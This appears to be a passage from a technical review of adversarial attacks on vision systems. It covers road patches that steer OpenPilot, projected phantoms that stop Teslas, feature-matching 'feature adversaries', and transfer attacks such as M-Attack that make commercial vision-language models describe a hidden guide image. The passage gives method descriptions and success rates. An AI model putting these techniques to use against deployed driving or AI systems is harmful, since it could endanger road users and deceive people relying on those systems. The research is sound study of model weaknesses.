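In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that works in more than 80 car models. They designed grey patches that look like dirty road repairs, with stains darker than the lane lines. Each patch reproduced the real lines wherever it covered them, so the lines stayed visible, although the stains could still have outweighed them inside the network.

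The researchers took 40 short clips of real driving and tried to steer the car left and then right in each, which made 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. A motion model calculated where the car would go, and the researchers shifted and rotated the recorded frames to match. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the stains were, and successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

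The researchers also printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The detected lane lines bent to the left on a straight road, and the steering command went from 0.9 degrees right to 24.5 degrees left. This is the closest parallel to the left-turn claim, because the network's output describes a left-hand bend. But the researchers' search adjusted the patch's stains to bend the planned path as much as possible, so we can't tell from the output whether the hidden layers were in a state like that of a real bend.

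A comparison with two simpler attacks narrows the possibilities. One was a single white line, 10 cm wide, drawn across the same area. The researchers tried every straight line between points spaced 20 cm apart on the near and far edges, and kept the most effective. The other used a stained patch optimised for a single frame, with random shifts and angles, instead of for the whole sequence of frames the car would see. These are the percentages of successful attacks:

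| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained patch | 66.25 | 82.50 | 90.75 | 100 |
| Drawn lane line | 2.50 | 13.75 | 31.25 | 53.75 |
| Patch optimised for one frame | 0 | 8.75 | 21.25 | 50.00 |

The drawn line almost never worked at 12 metres, so resemblance to one ordinary lane line can't explain why the patch works so well. The comparison is uneven, because the patch has many adjustable pixels and the line has only two endpoints. A single straight line also doesn't look much like a left-hand bend. The network may still have responded to the stains as it does to a bend, or the stains may only have disturbed its output.

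The drawn line's failure also seems to conflict with the success of the Tesla stickers, which were far smaller. The roads may explain the difference. Sato and colleagues drew their line on roads that already had lane markings, while the stickers worked where the markings had stopped. A false line might fool a system only where there is no real one. This is a guess, because the two experiments used different systems.

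The single-frame patch performed poorly because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. An error in one frame moves a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The car leaves its lane only if the network makes similar errors in frame after frame while the view changes.

In another test, the researchers fed the false lane lines directly into the software after the detection step, and a real Toyota hit cardboard boxes in all ten attacked runs. This tested the car's safety features rather than its perception. The researchers did not examine hidden activations, but OpenPilot's code is public and their dataset contains over 33 hours of ordinary driving, so it should be possible to compare activations on patched frames with those on frames from real left-hand bends.

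### Pictures of people and stop signs

Showing a driving system a picture of an object is a simpler way to make it respond as if the object were there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X braked. A projected road sign caused false notifications from a Mobileye 630, a commercial driver-assistance device. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues made a stop sign appear for half a second in the corner of a fast-food advertisement on a roadside screen, and a Model X stopped in the middle of the road.

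These results describe only the cars' behaviour, but it is specific enough to favour the explanation that the cars mistook the pictures for real objects. The pictures covered no cue that the car needed, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to make a car stop as if for a stop sign. However, a person would also recognise the projected figure as a picture of a pedestrian. The vision network correctly identified what the picture showed, but the car treated the picture as a solid object, which is a different failure from responding to a black line as if it were a kerb.

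Part of the error may lie outside the network. The Tesla's depth sensors had no object to detect, but the car still acted on the camera's result. Nassi and colleagues attribute this to a "better safe than sorry" policy. They also built a phantom detector from four small networks, which judge an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image alone. The detector reached a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. The image therefore contained enough information to tell a phantom from a real object, but the original systems had not learned to do this in training.

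### Why a commercial car can shrug off an attack

Tests on road signs show that a car's behaviour can depend only loosely on what its network detects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Attacks were much less successful in a broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). The researchers used publicly available networks to design stickers that would make stop signs and 25 mph signs undetectable, then tried them on four popular car models, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and network.

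Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two that worked did so every time. Faulty copies of the attacks probably don't explain the low total, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original papers' networks.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are *n* such moments and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chances are

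*p*ⁿ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for creating one.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time then fools the car in 35% of approaches, while one that creates a false sign 10% of the time fools it in 65%. In practice, the chances are not independent because neighbouring frames look alike, but creating a false sign is still easier than hiding a real one. When the researchers accounted for the car's memory, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less.

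A car that behaves correctly may have missed the sign in nine frames out of ten, so its behaviour is weak evidence that the attack failed inside the network.

Hiding attacks also don't show which explanation is right, because the system reports no sign in each case. When a stop sign goes undetected, the stickers may have had more influence on the network than the word "STOP", the network may have taken the sign for something else, or the detection score may have fallen below a threshold.

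### Newer driving models

Recent studies of attacks on end-to-end driving models mostly measure how badly the car drives. *UniAda* (2026) describes a search for one faint pattern that changes both steering and acceleration when added to any camera frame. On three end-to-end driving models, the pattern caused steering errors 6.6, 8.6 and 2.9 degrees larger than those caused by DeepManeuver, the closest rival method. The pattern is too faint for a person to see, so it can't cover a lane line as a patch can. Apart from that, a steering error in degrees is consistent with all three readings.

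Closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it sees next, are more realistic, but their scores reveal even less about what went wrong. *AD²* (2026) describes such tests in a simulator, with attacks on two end-to-end drivers, Transfuser and Interfuser. One of the attacks can change each pixel by at most 4 or 8 steps. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. A car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 48, whether it mistook a shadow for a kerb or drifted for some other reason.

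A model can also drive badly without misreading the scene. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, did much worse when the surrounding cars drove aggressively. The images were not altered to deceive the models and showed the other cars where they actually were, so the models may have represented the traffic correctly and still chosen a poor response. Researchers studying adversarial images have to rule out the same possibility before attributing a crash to mistaken perception.

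Driving models built on vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, offer another kind of evidence because they can describe the scene. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested two such driving models, Dolphins and DriveLM, and four general models adapted to driving tasks. In tests where the answers did not affect the next image, its attack lowered their scores by 19.60% on average, compared with 4.68% for standard gradient attacks. An attacked model's description of a clear road as blocked would be more informative than a steering angle. But the description is another output, and a model might get it wrong for reasons unrelated to whatever changes its driving.

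### Robots attacked through their image encoders

Attackers can reach the internal code more directly in robot-control models. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and outputs a movement. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of codes, one for each small square of the image. A language model then combines these codes with the instruction to produce the action. The language model receives the image only through these codes, so an attacker who controls them controls the visual information the robot acts on.

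Many attacks still target the final action. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) places a printed patch in the scene or on the robot's arm and adjusts it to maximise the straight-line distance between the correct movement and the one the model produces, so an error of 10 cm to the left counts the same as one of 10 cm to the right. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) seeks a single patch that works across moments, viewpoints and scenes, and judges it by measures such as how far the action deviates. Neither objective requires the robot to respond as if it were in another familiar situation.

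*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the internal codes of OpenVLA, an open robot-control model. For each frame, its method records the code that the model's image encoder produces for the unaltered image, then runs a gradient attack on the image with that code as the reference. This measures how far the attack moves the code from the original, but not whether the new code resembles that of another scene. A code far from the original can be close to that of a familiar scene, such as an empty table, or in a region that no training image ever reached. Telling these apart requires a comparison with the codes of other scenes, which is also still missing for the painted lines.

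## Can almost any image be given the internal code of another?

In large image classifiers, an image can usually be given the internal code of another if the attacker knows the network's weights and copies the code from a late layer. Sabour and colleagues showed this by making small changes to photographs until their internal codes nearly matched those of unrelated photographs. They called the altered photographs feature adversaries, to distinguish them from label adversaries, which are made only to get a wrong label.

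Their experiments measure the distance between the code of an altered image and the code of another scene, which the painted-lines papers do not. But their search aimed to make the two codes similar, so the results show that a small change can do this and leave open whether attacks with a different goal, such as making a car swerve, do it too.

### How to copy a code

The method needs a source image *I_s*, a guide image *I_g* and a layer *k* of the network. If φ_*k*(*I*) is the layer's code for an image *I*, the attacker looks for the image that minimises

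‖φ_*k*(*I*) − φ_*k*(*I_g*)‖²,

while keeping every colour value within δ, usually 10 steps out of 255, of its value in *I_s*. The formula doesn't mention labels, so any change of label is a side effect.

The search starts from the source image and uses the gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates how the gradient is changing from its recent values, and so chooses better steps than the current gradient alone would give.

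Suppose a layer has only two units, and its code is (0, 5) for the source image and (4, 2) for the guide image. These codes are 5 apart. If the search finds an altered image with the code (3.5, 2.4), the remaining distance to the guide is about 0.64, or 0.13 of the original distance. At Caffenet's FC7 layer, the remaining distance averaged 0.12 of the original.

### How close the copies came

Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and altered the source image in each pair to copy the guide's code at layer FC7. Caffenet gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's. On other networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two trained to recognise places, 97% to 100% of the altered images received the guide's label.

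A larger test covered more than 20,000 pairs. Even with δ = 5, more than 80% of the original distance to the guide remained in only 0.1% of them. With δ = 10, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, closer than any real photograph of the same kind of object. However, these pairs combined about 3,000 guides with only 20 source images, so the test is stronger evidence that an image can take on many different codes than that many different images can do so.

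The altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of the 100 pairs tested on Caffenet, and they shared at least two in 95%. On GoogLeNet the figures were 87% and 100%.

Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the altered codes lay where codes of natural images lie. They took the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 of them, and centred it on the guide. The altered codes were about as probable under this distribution as ordinary neighbours. A second check compared directions. For each of the 15 reference codes *x_i*, it takes the cosine of the angle between the direction from the altered code *z* to *x_i* and the direction from the guide *g* to *x_i*, and averages the results:

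Ω(*z*, *g*) = (1/15) Σ ⟨*x_i* − *z*, *x_i* − *g*⟩ / (‖*x_i* − *z*‖ ‖*x_i* − *g*‖).

A value of 1 means that the directions from the altered code to the surrounding codes match those from the guide, and the altered codes again scored well. But both checks give better scores to codes closer to the guide. Ω approaches 1 as *z* approaches *g* from any direction, including directions in which no natural image lies. The checks rule out a code that is fairly near the guide but oddly placed, but they add little when the code is already nearer than the guide's natural neighbours.

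### The likeness begins late in the network

An image with the guide's code at FC7 still differs from the guide in its early layers. Sabour and colleagues used Mahendran and Vedaldi's method to reconstruct pictures from an altered image's codes at different layers. Pictures reconstructed from the early layers looked like the source, and those from later layers looked like the guide. The change came at the layer they had chosen to copy.

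Early layers were also harder to copy. At the second convolutional layer, changing each pixel by up to 10 steps left 0.66 of the original distance, and it took 20 steps to reduce this to half. Sabour and colleagues raised the bound for these layers, which made the alterations easier to see, but they still could not make out the guide in the altered images. The altered image and its guide looked very different but had nearly the same code in the late layers, which makes them related to what perception researchers call metamers.

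### Comparison with label adversaries

Sabour and colleagues also made label adversaries with an earlier method by Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for the smallest perturbation that yields a chosen wrong label. They then repeated the neighbourhood tests, this time around the code nearest to that of each altered image. A feature adversary lay in a crowded part of the class if its nearest neighbour did. Label adversaries lie further from their nearest neighbours, and there was little connection between how crowded the two locations were. The Gaussian fitted around the neighbour also described label adversaries badly.

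The two kinds of image also switch on different units. Sabour and colleagues counted the units with non-zero activations for both the altered image and its source, as a percentage of those active for either:

| Layer | Feature adversaries (%) | Label adversaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78 | 94 |
| Third convolutional layer | 60 | 85 |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33 | 70 |
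| FC7 | 12 | 39 |

The number of active units changed little in the convolutional layers, so the feature adversaries had switched off many of the source's units and switched on others, instead of just adding activity.

Part of this gap may come from the size of the perturbations. The search for a label adversary favours the smallest change that produces the wrong label, while the search for a feature adversary can use any change within the bound. A label attack that continued after the label changed might move the image further into the wrong class, so the comparison doesn't show how closely activations under label attacks in general resemble those of the wrong class.

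### A linear approximation is not enough

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the way many tiny changes add up in a network that is almost linear. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this could account for their images. Near the source image, a network's code is approximately

φ(*I*) ≈ φ(*I_s*) + *J*(*I* − *I_s*),

where *J* is a table of gradients that records how fast each unit changes with each colour value. If the network were nearly linear within the bound, an attacker could replace it with this formula, find the best image under the formula, and get about the same result from the real network.

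The images found this way never came closer to the guide at FC7 than 80% of the original distance, while the full search with δ = 10 reached 12%. Sabour and colleagues also tried a related shortcut, taking one large step along the sign of the gradient, but the resulting codes fitted in among the guide's neighbours less well than those from the full search.

This counts against the idea that one straight-line approximation explains the copying. The gradients measured at the source don't stay valid all the way to the edge of the bound. Adding up small changes may still be important, because the full search recomputes the gradient after each step. It can add up many small changes under one approximation, move, and start again under a new one.

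### Untrained networks

The most surprising result came from networks that had learned nothing. Sabour and colleagues replaced Caffenet's trained weights with random ones and ran the same search. One version used the ordinary random weights with which training begins. Another used orthonormal weights, meaning that the lists of weights are at right angles to each other and have length 1. This is the average share of the original distance that remained at FC7:

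| Largest change per colour value | Trained | Orthonormal random | Ordinary random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At the second convolutional layer, training made copying somewhat easier. With a change of 10 steps, 0.66 of the distance remained in the trained network, against 0.78 with random orthonormal weights and 0.81 with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues concluded that feature adversaries may be a property of the network's architecture.

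A rough calculation, which scales up the earlier example of units with random weights of +1 and −1, suggests why learning isn't needed. If *n* inputs can each change by ε, an attacker can push *k* units up or down in any chosen pattern by about 0.8ε*n*/√*k* each. With Caffenet's 154,587 inputs, FC7's 4,096 units and ε = 10/255, that is about 76. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3 at each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a unit's totals for them differ by about 0.3√*n*, or 118, because the contributions mostly cancel. The small change could therefore close almost two-thirds of the gap. Caffenet has several layers and its units aren't simple sums, so the calculation doesn't describe it directly, but it does show that a large image gives an attacker a great deal of freedom, whatever the weights are.

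An attacker can make the internal codes of a car image and a dog image match almost as well in a network with random weights as in a trained one. The untrained network has learned nothing about cars or dogs, so this result undermines the common interpretation that a match between a slightly altered car and a dog shows that the trained network has learned something odd about them.

The natural reply is that the architecture makes a code easy to copy, but training gives the code its meaning. In an untrained network, the layers after FC7 don't turn the dog's code into a meaningful label, so copying it causes no mistake. In a trained network, the last layer turns that code into the label "dog", so the altered car image gets this label too.

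The reply is correct, but it supports only part of the original claim. Every layer after FC7 receives the image only through FC7, so if two images have the same code there, the network must give them the same output, whatever it has learned. The wrong label therefore shows only that the attacker could produce the dog's code by changing the car's pixels, not that the altered car contains anything the network learned to associate with dogs.

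There are also two reasons to doubt that architecture explains everything. First, for the random networks, Sabour and colleagues reported only distance ratios, not the neighbour tests that made the result for trained networks so convincing. If an untrained network crowds the codes of all photographs together, a gap of 0.12 of the distance between two codes may still contain many others. Second, in one case the copying stopped working even though the architecture stayed the same.

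### Where the method failed

That case was a version of Caffenet trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, or trained further, to recognise photographic styles. Sabour and colleagues could easily match the guide's final class scores, but at FC7 the search often stopped far from the guide's code. They suspected that fine-tuning had distorted the FC7 code to suit the new task, so that minimising Euclidean distance there was no longer useful. The layers were the same as in the original Caffenet, so the weights must have affected the result.

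The method also did badly on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. It worked for some images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. For others, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The rough calculation above would predict some trouble with small images, because the attacker's push grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the gap to be closed grows only with its square root. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values instead of 154,587. Sabour and colleagues did not settle the cause, and listed network depth and the type of image as other possible causes.

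### Faces, where the code is the output

Copying a code matters most where a system uses the code directly. Many face-recognition systems remove the classifier's last layer, because they must recognise people who were not in the training data. They store an average code for each person and accept a new photograph if its code is close enough to the stored one.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked such systems with a faster version of the method. They computed the gradient of half the squared distance to the target code, scaled it so that the most affected pixel changed by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and subtracted it from the image. They repeated this until the system accepted the face as the target, up to 500 times. The attack had no fixed limit on how much the image could change, so they measured the visibility of the changes afterwards with a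 similarity score on which 1 means no visible difference.

The systems accepted a stranger's face about once in 1,000 ordinary attempts. Six people from outside the dataset then used altered photographs to try to pass as each of its 2,622 identities. Every attempt succeeded, with average similarity scores between 0.987 and 0.996. Against the complete network, including its last layer, about 98% of attempts succeeded. The 41 to 45 failures per attacker mostly involved the same targets, whom Rozsa and colleagues thought the network already had difficulty recognising.

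In this experiment the target was an average of many photographs, so no single image had the code that the attack copied. Rozsa and colleagues point out that the target can be any list of activations. This fits the geometric explanation of why copying is easy, and it makes the copies weaker evidence of a special connection between the two faces.

### Do copied codes carry over to other networks?

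Testing whether the attack transfers between networks can avoid the problem that the untrained networks raised. Suppose an attacker alters an image to match a guide's code in one network, then shows it to another network with different weights. If the match depended only on having so many pixels to adjust, the changes would be specific to the first network's weights, and there would be no reason to expect them to work in the second. If the second network's code for the image also moves towards its own code for the guide, the perturbation has probably affected something that both networks learned.

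In the first results, Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their adversarial images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. The perturbation disrupted the other networks without reproducing the guide's internal code in them.

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) got much further on CIFAR-10. They changed images by about 18 steps out of 255 to copy a guide image's activations at one layer of a network, then tested the images on a ResNet-50 classifier. With DenseNet-121 as the first network, ResNet-50 gave 75.1% of the images the guide's class, compared with 42.5% for the best attack on the output alone. The results depended heavily on the layer. Deep layers worked best in DenseNet-121 and middle layers in VGG19, whichever network they attacked. They concluded that well-trained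 networks of different designs have similar late representations.

Their own ImageNet test limits that conclusion. The attack caused errors in 80.6% of cases, but only 2.6% of the images received the guide's class, hardly more than the 2.3% for the best output attack. Inkawhich and colleagues attributed this to less accurate networks, which they thought arrange the classes differently. Reaching the right class is also much harder on ImageNet because it has a thousand classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

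Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that the result depends on how the first network was trained. They started with ResNet-50 networks that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With each network they copied the codes of 10 guide images onto 990 other images, which gave 9,900 altered images, with changes of at most 16 steps. They then showed these images to ordinary networks and measured the cosine similarity between each altered image's code and its guide's. The column headings give the length of the largest perturbation in the first network's adversarial training:

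| Network tested | None | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Results can be compared only within a row, because unrelated images may already have fairly similar codes in one network and very different ones in another. In each row, a little adversarial training made the copies carry over better, but a lot of it undid most or all of the gain. Copies from an ordinary network carried over poorly in most cases.

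Attacks on the label followed the same pattern. VGG16 put 40.0% of images in the chosen class when the first network was ordinary and 78.8% when it was slightly robust. For CLIP, the share rose from 0.4% to as much as 26.7%.

Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks share fewer features with each other than researchers had assumed, while a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of all the networks they tested. They suggest that strong adversarial training goes too far because it makes a network insensitive to fragile patterns that ordinary networks use. Another possible explanation for the transfer results is that networks trained on similar data pack their features together in similar ways. Either way, the pattern depends on training, since the first networks all had the same architecture but only some produced copies that carried over.

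### Matching codes in vision-language models

This kind of attack has a practical use against commercial vision-language models. An attacker can't see their weights, but many of these models rely on image encoders similar to CLIP, a public model trained to give a picture and its caption similar codes. The attacker alters a photograph until its code in several public encoders resembles that of a guide image, then uploads the altered photograph and asks the commercial model to describe it.

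Matching the code of the whole image fails almost completely. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches parts of the image instead. At each of 300 steps, it crops a random region covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and raises the cosine similarity between the crop's code and that of a crop from the guide. It averages this similarity over three versions of CLIP.

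They tested 100 image pairs with changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. The commercial model described both the altered image and the guide, and a language model scored how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. M-Attack succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell to 82% with changes of up to 8 steps and 26% with up to 4.

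Li and colleagues also found that matching whole images gave the highest similarity in the public encoders but the lowest attack success on the commercial models. A very close match apparently fits details of the public encoders' weights that other models don't share, as the results from untrained networks would suggest.

Later methods were designed to capture more of the guide. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) describes FOA-Attack, which matches codes for parts of the guide as well as for the whole. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) explains that such methods match parts because a single code for the whole image leaves out much of the structure in its individual patches.

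Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, traced another weakness to M-Attack's random crops. Two crops that share most of their pixels produce gradients almost at right angles, so successive steps push the image in unrelated directions. This happens because these encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of squares, and a tiny shift changes the contents of every square.

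Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of *K* = 10 crops at each step. If a crop's gradient is a shared direction plus an error of variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/*K* + ρσ²(*K* − 1)/*K*.

With unrelated errors, ten crops reduce the variance to a tenth. The method also aims at two further images that resemble the guide, so the search depends less on the peculiarities of one picture. Zhao and colleagues tested it against earlier methods on newer models, with changes of up to 16 steps. These are the percentages of successful attacks:

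| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image match in one encoder | 0–2 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| FOA-Attack | 44 | 45 | 87 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more public models | 73 | 75 | 99 |

The attack succeeded 98% of the time against OpenAI's o3, the one reasoning model that Zhao and colleagues report on separately. In some cases its output mentioned suspicious visual flaws but still described the guide. They explain that reasoning in text doesn't change the codes that the image encoder produces.

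Such rates depend heavily on the test. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports 26% success on Claude 3.5 for its own method and 7% for M-Attack, although Li and colleagues had reported 29% for M-Attack. When Zhao and colleagues tried SGHA-Attack on the three newer models, it succeeded in only 1% to 3% of cases. Each team was comparing its own method with rival methods. Success rates vary just as widely across open models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used randomly paired images and reports targeted success above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger perturbations, but about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every perturbation size tested.

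Success in these tests also requires much less than copying the guide's internal code. Nobody outside the companies can measure the internal codes of GPT-6 Astra, so the tests rely on the model's description of the image, and a loose likeness to the guide counts as a success. Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions against keywords that people had assigned to each guide, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". M-Attack-V2 produced all the keywords in only 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The descriptions often included only part of the guide's content.

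The perturbations that work on commercial models may differ in kind from those that fooled Caffenet. Sabour and colleagues saw little structure in theirs. Li and colleagues found that failed perturbations resembled uniform noise, while successful ones concentrated details of the guide in particular regions, visible when the perturbation is magnified. If an altered photograph contains a faint picture of the guide, a model that describes the guide has partly detected something that is in the image. Researchers could test how often this happens by showing people the magnified perturbations without the photographs and checking whether the attacks work mainly when people can name the guide.

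## Do ordinary adversarial examples resemble the wrong class inside?

Most attackers want only a wrong output, regardless of which activations produce it. Even so, in the last layers of image classifiers, the altered image's activations often end up close to those of the wrong class, especially when the attack keeps altering the image after the label has changed. Attacks that look for the smallest change that flips the label often leave the activations among those of the image's own class, and early layers show little resemblance to the wrong class under any of these attacks. There is also strong evidence against resemblance. The activations of attacked images tend to change from layer to layer in ways that those of ordinary images don't, and in a set of simulated games, an attack produced activations unlike those of normal play.

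### Looking up an image's neighbours at every layer

A direct way to follow an image through a network is to find, at each layer, the training images whose activations are closest to its own. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) built a classifier this way in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. It finds 75 neighbours at each layer. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours that have a different one, and it chooses the label with the fewest mismatches.

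Suppose a network with four layers labels an altered image of a panda "gibbon". The image has 75 neighbours at each layer. Pandas make up 70 of them at the first layer, then 65, 45 and 5, and the rest are gibbons. Across all four layers, "panda" has 115 mismatches and "gibbon" has 185, so the method chooses "panda" instead of the network's label. The method also compares the 115 mismatches with the counts for ordinary images set aside for this purpose. If only 4% of those images have 115 or more mismatches, "panda" has a credibility of 0.04, which means that the training data support it poorly.

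Papernot and McDaniel tried three attacks. One was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and another repeats that step many times at a smaller size. The third, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. This table gives the percentage of attacked images that received the correct label, first from the network alone and then from the neighbours:

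| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 27.1 → 54.9 | 9.3 → 28.6 | 12.3 → 22.3 |
| Many small steps | 0.7 → 16.8 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 6.5 → 13.6 |
| Smallest change | 0.7 → 94.4 | 4.7 → 80.5 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

Most images altered by the smallest-change attack still had enough neighbours of the right class to outvote the wrong label, but few images altered by the attack that takes many small steps did. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the many-step attack gives images some characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why these images often fool other networks.

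The wrong class rarely had as much support as it would for a real member, though. On traffic signs, the network often gave its wrong labels more than 90% confidence under the two step-based attacks, while the credibility of the neighbours' choice was below 0.5 for most images. In the lower layers, the neighbours of attacked images also had a wider mix of labels than those of ordinary images. The attack seems to make the image's class ambiguous before the later layers assign it a wrong one.

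### Attacks that stop early and attacks that keep going

Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, compared four attacks. They trained two small networks on MNIST digits and a deeper one on CIFAR-10 photographs, and made about 12,000 adversarial examples for each. They took the examples from one class that the network mistook for a particular other class, and found each example's nearest neighbours among the training images of those two classes. At each layer, the share of neighbours from the true class shows which of the two classes the example is closer to.

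In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the true class. Towards the end of the network, the result depended on the attack:

| Attack | What it keeps small | Average Euclidean change on CIFAR-10 | Neighbours in the last hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Euclidean size of the change | 0.21 | Often mostly from the true class |
| Elastic-net | Sum of all the changes | 0.29 | Often mostly from the true class |
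| Pixel by pixel | Number of changed pixels | 2.19 | Slightly more from the wrong class |
| Projected gradient descent | Largest change to any pixel | 1.46 | Mostly from the wrong class |

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Su and colleagues also used, is a bounded attack that takes many small steps. In the CIFAR-10 network and one of the MNIST networks, almost all the neighbours of PGD images came from the wrong class after several layers. In the other MNIST network, which was convolutional, the neighbours switched to the wrong class only at the end.

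The size of the change can't fully explain the differences, because the pixel-by-pixel attack made larger changes than PGD in Euclidean terms but had a weaker effect on the neighbours. A better explanation may be when each attack stops. The pixel-by-pixel attack ends as soon as the label changes, and the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks search for the smallest change that changes the label. PGD searches for the most misleading image within its bound, so it can push an image far past the point where the label changes. This would also fit the label adversaries of Sabour and colleagues, which came from a search for the smallest change and lay relatively far from their neighbours. Researchers could test this explanation by running PGD and recording the neighbours when the label changes and again after further steps.

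An image can have the label of one class and the neighbours of another. Suppose a single number determines the label, with cats below 0 and dogs above. The training cats lie between −4 and −0.5, and the training dogs between 3 and 7. An altered cat at 0.2 gets the label "dog", though its nearest neighbours are all cats. The nearest-average rule would exclude this case, but real networks follow that rule only approximately.

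Counting neighbours from only two classes also has a drawback. The shares always add up to 100%, so an image that is far from both classes still appears to belong to one of them. Pócoš and colleagues therefore used a second measure, which expresses each code **x** as the closest possible mixture of nearby training codes **x**_*i*. It finds the weights α_*i* that minimise

‖Σα_*i* **x**_*i* − **x**‖, where every α_*i* ≥ 0 and Σα_*i* = 1.

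They also used the same weights to blend the training pictures themselves into one picture per layer, then measured its distance from the pictures of each class, which makes layers of different sizes comparable. PGD again had the strongest effect. The blended pictures moved towards the wrong class gradually in the fully connected MNIST network, and mostly in the last few hidden layers of the two convolutional networks.

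Some of the likeness existed before the attack, since unaltered images were already closer, on average, to the class they would later be mistaken for than to the other wrong classes. An attack that accepts any wrong label tends to reach a class the image already resembles, so researchers should measure both how close the image ends up to that class and how much closer the attack brought it.

Pócoš and colleagues also made noise patterns that the networks assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence. In most layers, the activations of adversarial photographs and digits mixed with those of ordinary test images, while those of the noise patterns stayed separate in every layer. Near the end of the network, the noise patterns split into ten groups, one per class, but these groups were still separate from the real images. A network can therefore assign an input to a class with high confidence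 even when the input's activations don't resemble those of real images in that class.

### Leaping from one class average to another

Su and colleagues found stronger evidence for resemblance. The activations of attacked images aligned closely with wrong-class averages, an effect they call "cluster leaping". Random noise with the same variance as the attack barely disturbed how tightly each class clustered around its average. When they grouped PGD-attacked images by true label, this clustering disappeared. The alignment appeared only when they grouped the images by the network's predicted labels.

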